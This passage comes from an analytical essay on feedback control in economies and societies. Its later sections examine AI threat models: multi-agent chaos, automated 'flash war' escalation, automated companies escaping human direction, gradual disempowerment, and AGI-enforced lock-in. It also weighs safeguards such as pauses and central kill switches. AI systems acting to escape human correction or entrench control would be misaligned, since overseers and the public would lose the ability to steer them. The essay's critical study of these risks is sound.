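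Engineers normally receive a set point from someone else. Okun likewise assumes that someone has already chosen the ideal level of output for an economy, and he acknowledges that this avoids a harder question. His own example shows that an output target leaves out other effects that matter to people. He calls the Federal Reserve's performance in 1966 magnificent as stabilisation, yet it gained a bad reputation because high interest rates hurt home building so badly.

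A disagreement about aims can look like a badly tuned loop. If a city tightens rent limits after one election and loosens them after the next, the council may be responding promptly to a new majority each time. Lowering the gain would then only make the council slower to do what voters asked. People also present one aim as another. Okun notes that supporters of a larger public sector may use a slump to argue for spending they wanted anyway, while supporters of a smaller one may use inflation to argue for cuts.

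When two controllers with integral action have different set points for the same quantity, both can increase their output until they reach their limits. Suppose a heater is set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner in the same room is set to 18, and each increases its output for as long as its own error lasts. At any temperature, at least one of them has an error, and both end up running at full power. Two government agencies with opposite aims could waste money in the same way.

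### Many controllers, and Ashby's law

Societies contain many overlapping controllers, including central banks, courts, companies and families. This counts against the argument because one controller can make up for another's failure. For example, when a factory closes, relatives may lend money to laid-off workers before the first benefit payment arrives.

But controllers that correct the same error can together overcorrect. With a delay of one step, the simple loop is stable up to a gain of 1. If two agencies each correct 60 percent of the error, either would be stable alone, but their combined gain is 1.2, so the swings grow. Overlap is therefore safest when the controllers deal with different problems or know what the others are doing.

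The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a more formal reason for having many controllers in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety says that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose 12 kinds of problem reach an office that has only 3 possible responses, and the same response to two different problems always gives two different results. The office must use at least one response for four or more of the problems, so there will be at least four different results. In general,

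number of different results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The office would need 12 responses to get the same result every time. The economist Jan Tinbergen found a related rule, that a government usually needs at least as many policy instruments as it has targets.

Beer used Ashby's law to argue that factories should solve most of their own problems, since no ministry could have a response for every problem. One could equally use the same law to argue for more automation, because software can set a separate price or heating schedule for every household.

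The law has several limits as an argument about government. Its proof assumes that one response never gives the same good result for two different problems, but a toll often does, since the same higher price can thin out traffic after a concert, a football match or a snowstorm. The law also concerns only the number of responses, not whether they are the right ones, how late they arrive or how strong they are, so a controller with plenty of variety can still oscillate. And a government could satisfy the law by making the population less varied instead of serving its variety, for example by forbidding people to strike or move house so that there are fewer disturbances.

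### When the analogy explains something

Calling a society a feedback system is an explanation, rather than a metaphor, if one can name the variable that the controller measures, the delay, the gain, and a prediction that could turn out to be false. The delay and gain can be rough estimates, but they have to come from evidence. Too many of the numbers in Forrester's world model were assumptions.

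| Claim | Measured variable | Delay | Gain | Prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toll keeps Washington's express lanes moving | Number and speed of cars | Minutes | About 1.5 fewer cars out of 17 for an extra 25 cents | Fewer cars enter when the price rounds up |
| A one-day average makes Bitcoin Cash's blocks come in bursts | Time between blocks | One day | How much computing power moves when rewards change | The daily cycle ends when the rule changes |
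| Friedman: active policy adds to economic swings | National income | Months, but disputed | Size of the policy's effects, estimated from models | A fixed rule would have made income steadier |
| Stevens: false and exaggerated news makes society unstable | None | None | None | None |
| More automated control makes society less stable | None | None | None | None |

A metaphor can still help researchers decide what to measure, as Deutsch's four quantities do. Suppose someone explains a city's housing booms by saying that builders respond to high rents three years late. In the simple loop, a full swing near the limit of stability takes about four times the delay, so the booms should come roughly every twelve years, and the explanation is wrong if they come every five.

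The general claim about automation can also be tested if it is narrow enough. Suppose that in the electricity market described earlier, 20 percent of consumption follows the live price and the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity is 0.4. If that share doubles to 40 percent and nothing else changes, the ratio rises to 0.8. A disturbance that alternately raises and lowers the price by 1 percent should then produce swings of 5 percent instead of 1.7 percent. Above a share of 50 percent, the swings should grow without any further disturbance. A supplier that expanded live pricing in stages could compare its price records with these figures.

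## Instability and lock-in in a largely automated civilisation

In most of the loops described so far, people still make some of the decisions, such as which lane to drive in or when to do the laundry. Suppose instead that an AI agent picks a family's electricity supplier, the supplier's AI sets the price, and a bank's AI decides which suppliers get loans. These systems may adjust to one another thousands of times before the family sees its monthly bill. They may also learn, so the gain of the loop can change even if nobody installs a new device or writes a new rule.

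Nobody has recorded a society-wide failure of an automated control system. The evidence so far consists of a few failures in single systems, such as markets; some mathematics and simulations of simple agents; and several arguments about where automation could lead.

### Agents that learn from one another

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes a group of AI agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities and the rules by which they change. These quantities are the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings, plus their strategies if the agents learn. How fast the strategies change depends on settings such as the learning rate.

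Such a system can settle, but it can also cycle, become chaotic or switch abruptly from one kind of behaviour to another. A textbook equation called the logistic map shows all of these. Imagine that agents choose every hour whether to use a shared data service. They hear about it from current users, but crowding drives them away:

share next hour = r × share now × (1 − share now)

Here r is how strongly the agents respond.

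| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2.8 | 40% | 67% | 62% | 66% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| r = 3.2 | 40% | 77% | 57% | 78% | 51% | 80% | 51% |
| r = 3.9 | 40% | 94% | 23% | 70% | 79% | 65% | 89% |
| r = 3.9, slightly different start | 40.1% | 94% | 23% | 69% | 55% | 97% | 13% |

At 3.9 the movement is chaotic, meaning it never settles into a repeating pattern and tiny differences at the start become large ones. The last two rows are almost the same for three hours, but by hour 20 one has 89 percent of the agents using the service and the other has 13 percent. The equation contains no randomness, but predicting the share of agents using the service at hour 20 would require measuring the share at hour 0 far more exactly.

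The service switches from settling to cycling at r = 3. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of abrupt change a phase transition. An operator who watched r creep from 2.8 to 2.99 would notice only that the service took longer to settle after each disturbance.

Researchers have found all of these patterns in models of learning agents. A single agent using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the simulated investment fund, finds the best strategy under modest conditions, but several agents using it together can cycle endlessly. In some models, chaos becomes typical as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is the best strategy in these auctions, but automated bidders can fail to settle on it. Hammond and colleagues know of no observed chaos in the most advanced AI systems,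 and they note that most of this research uses small, abstract games and simple learning methods.

Hammond and colleagues' claim about speed has better support from real events. Competition pushes firms to use agents that act faster than their supervisors can, so people have less chance to correct problems. The main example is the flash crash of 2010, and they expect more instability wherever the number of fast agents grows. But speed only hinders correction by humans, and an automatic pause helped end that crash. They suggest similar safeguards for AI agents, including enforced pauses, limits on how much and how often agents learn, and a return to earlier strategies if behaviour goes outside a set range.

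### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a military analyst and former US Army Ranger, asked in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, whether the same thing could happen in war. His argument for a "flash war" runs roughly as follows:

1. The side that reacts faster has an advantage, so armed forces automate and their rivals have to keep up.
2. Beyond a certain speed, people can't step in between one move and the next, as in share trading.
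3. Rival systems can interact in ways that neither side intended, and each response can provoke a stronger one.
4. Fighting could therefore escalate before any leader has decided that it should.

A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of gain. Suppose country A answers every attack with 1.2 times as much force, and country B answers with 0.9 times as much. Each full exchange then multiplies the force by 1.08, which is the gain, so the force doubles after nine exchanges. Diplomats have nine days to act before it doubles if each exchange takes a day, but only nine seconds if each takes a second. If B answers with 0.8 times as much force, the gain is 0.96 and the fighting dies down at either speed. Fast exchanges leave no time for anyone to lower the gain, so countries would have to set limits on automatic responses in advance.

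The first two premises already have some support. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons have fully automated engagement modes. But a weapon that automatically fires at incoming missiles can't order an invasion, and governments have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves.

In her article on the interview, Rodriguez recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 saw a warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. A person in the loop helps only if he is free to reject such a warning. The AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) with a story about two countries. People monitor each country's warning system, but they are under public orders to retaliate with everything if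 an attack appears, so one malfunction still starts a war that kills everyone.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that claims about escalation are untested because they rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames. It also argues that better information can reduce tension, as when software correctly identifies a suspected missile as a research rocket. The lack of testing is a serious objection to treating a flash war as a forecast. The paper is less reassuring than it may seem, though, because nobody has tested whether better information would calm two automated armies either.

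### Production that nobody directs

Critch is more concerned with what he calls robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue regardless of who carries out their steps. His harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, writes in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer in a market explain the outcome better than particular firms do.

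The dangerous example is competition between automated companies:

1. Companies that let AI make their decisions work faster, so the others have to follow or lose business.
2. This happens whichever jobs go first. In one version of the story AI replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. Countries with strict rules fall behind and relax them.
3. Automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they no longer need human workers or customers.
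4. People realise too late that this production has stopped serving them. By then they depend on it for basic needs and can't shut it down.
5. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch aptly describes competitive pressure as a control loop. If one company slows down so that people can check its decisions, its customers move to faster rivals, and automation continues at almost the same pace. This negative feedback works well, which is dangerous because it keeps the economy on a course that nobody chose.

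The third premise is the weakest. An automated company could compete hard and still pay its profits to its owners, who would spend them on things people want. Looking after people might not slow it down much either. If one company reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while another of equal size spends a little on people and grows by 9 percent, then after 50 years the first will be only 1.6 times as large as the second, which will have grown 74-fold.

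People lose out only if something else happens. The larger company might use its wealth to change the law or take the smaller one's land. Owners might also give up control gradually, for example by ending their weekly meeting with the company's AI because rivals without such a meeting close deals sooner. All the owners might prefer that everyone kept the meeting, but any owner who was the only one to keep it would lose business.

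### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a broader account of how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
2. AI will do much of this work better or more cheaply, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
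3. Both kinds of influence then weaken. People who earn less have less to spend, and a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to please its citizens.
4. The loss spreads, because companies can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.
5. It could become permanent, because people would no longer have the means to reverse it.

Economies, governments and ideologies still depend heavily on people. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and that for over a century about 60 percent of national output has gone to pay for labour. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them. An army of machines might not refuse to fire, and AI systems could keep spreading an ideology after its human followers had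 gone.

In control terms, this is the loss of a corrective loop. Call the difference between what an institution does and what people want the gap. At each step other pressures add some drift to the gap, and people remove a fraction k of it:

next gap = present gap + drift − k × present gap

The gap settles at drift ÷ k. With a drift of 1, it settles at 2 if k is 0.5 and at 10 if k is 0.1. If k is 0, it grows forever. The gap doesn't oscillate, and there is no moment of collapse. Recovery from a shock also becomes slower as k falls, as in any loop with a low gain. The equation only illustrates the argument, because nobody has measured k for a real government.

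The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states become more independent of their citizens. *Position* (2026), which accepts their argument and proposes a tax on AI use, goes further, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong at least for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim, that the source of a state's income affects how it treats people but doesn't determine it.

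The proposed tax would also make governments depend more on AI and less on workers for revenue, even though *Position* calls for passing it before governments lose the incentive to care about their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend taxing AI, but they warn that redistribution can shift the problem from the economy to the state. Families who live on state payments have less bargaining power than families whose taxes fund the state.

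### Would people push back?

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is the most direct reply. He objects that these scenarios include only positive feedback, with each loss leading to another, and leave out the negative feedback that history suggests we should expect, such as protest, political conflict and organised refusal. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself provoke a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

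This objection is partly right, because k in the equation above need not fall steadily. If people notice a growing gap, they may strike, form political parties and correct more of it than before. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such resistance will weaken, because automated surveillance could stop a protest before it starts and because strikes lose their force once employers don't need the strikers. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will react while they still have something to withhold, and neither side has data that could settle it.

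*How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal for companies through which AI agents would act, responds to the same worry more briefly, on the grounds that people will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This formal power has some value, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the vote to survive in name while losing its effect. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

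Important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. The drift could happen if these teams do better because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well.

Permanent disempowerment is a much stronger claim than dependence on automation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the aims and the rules. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. A city that can't run its trains without software is dependent on that software, but it isn't disempowered if the council can still order a different timetable and get it.

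### A society that cannot change

Lock-in is a state of society that persists because someone has removed the means of changing it, or because those means have stopped working. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider an extreme form in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They then argue:

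1. Digital records can preserve an institution's aims almost perfectly. If each copy of a record has a 1 percent chance of an error at some point, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and among five about 0.001 percent, provided the errors are independent.
2. AI systems could pursue those aims faithfully for very long periods. They wouldn't age, and the institution could replace any system that drifted with an earlier copy.
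3. An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could stop anyone from overturning it.
4. Such an institution could therefore last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Past regimes fell to invasion, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years, or to the deaths of their leaders, new technology or rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world government run by loyal AI would face none of these threats in the same form. Ageing may matter less than it seems, though, because an analysis they cite found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without it.

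They claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and they are less sure of the second premise than of the others. They can't rule out every source of drift, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the aims its designers intend. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* lists this kind of stability among the weakest points in its author's argument about the importance of this century.

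The timescale is the hardest part to believe. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's risk of collapse would have to average about one in 1.4 million per year, and a test lasting a few decades could not establish that the risk was that low. An institution can last for shorter periods with a much higher risk. At 1 percent per year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years, which is long enough that most people living under it would never live under another.

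### Stable, bad and turbulent at once

A system can be stable in a bad state. Suppose software keeps a city's spending on homeless shelters almost constant at its 2030 level while people sleep outside. If a cold winter raises costs, the software cuts the next month's budget, and if a charity pays for extra beds, it closes some of the city's own.

Fast instability and lock-in can coexist because they concern different timescales. In the logistic map with r fixed at 3.9, the share of agents using the service changes erratically from hour to hour. Automated markets could likewise crash every few weeks for fifty years under a trading law that nobody can amend. Traders would find such a world chaotic, even though it might change little of historical importance over those decades.

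Instability could also lead to lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would have to make society more stable just to live out their own lifetimes. They might do this through measures such as central enforcement of treaties and constant checks on important AI systems. Once they had set these up, making the arrangement last much longer might take little extra effort.

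### When a remedy for one danger worsens the other

Automatic safeguards against fast failures usually treat unusual behaviour as a fault. Returning agents to their earlier strategies could stop a runaway price war between shops. But boycotts and sharp policy changes after an election also look unusual, so the same safeguard might undo them. Limiting how often AI systems may learn would dampen their reactions to each other, but also keep outdated rules in use for longer.

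A central switch that can stop every agent has a similar problem. It could end a cascade within seconds, but the government that controls it could also use it to shut down an opposition party's campaign. Dividing control among many companies and countries makes such abuse harder, but it leaves nobody able to stop a failure that spreads between them. It also strengthens the competition central to Critch's argument. Kulveit and colleagues note that even giving citizens more direct power over the state would make the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural shifts.

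Some measures avoid this conflict. The random delay in a car charger prevents a surge without giving anyone power over its owner. Emergency controls can expire after 90 days unless a parliament renews them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist all changes except those that people endorse, such as changes made by democratic vote. Automatic loops would then damp fast disturbances, while people could still change the set point through a slower loop.

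That arrangement works only if the slower loop still functions, and a failure of that loop could be hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. Neither measure would show directly whether a vote still changes anything. A parliament could test this by ordering a modest change to a working system's aim, such as reducing how often it may cut off a household's heating, and measuring how long it takes for households to get the extra heat.
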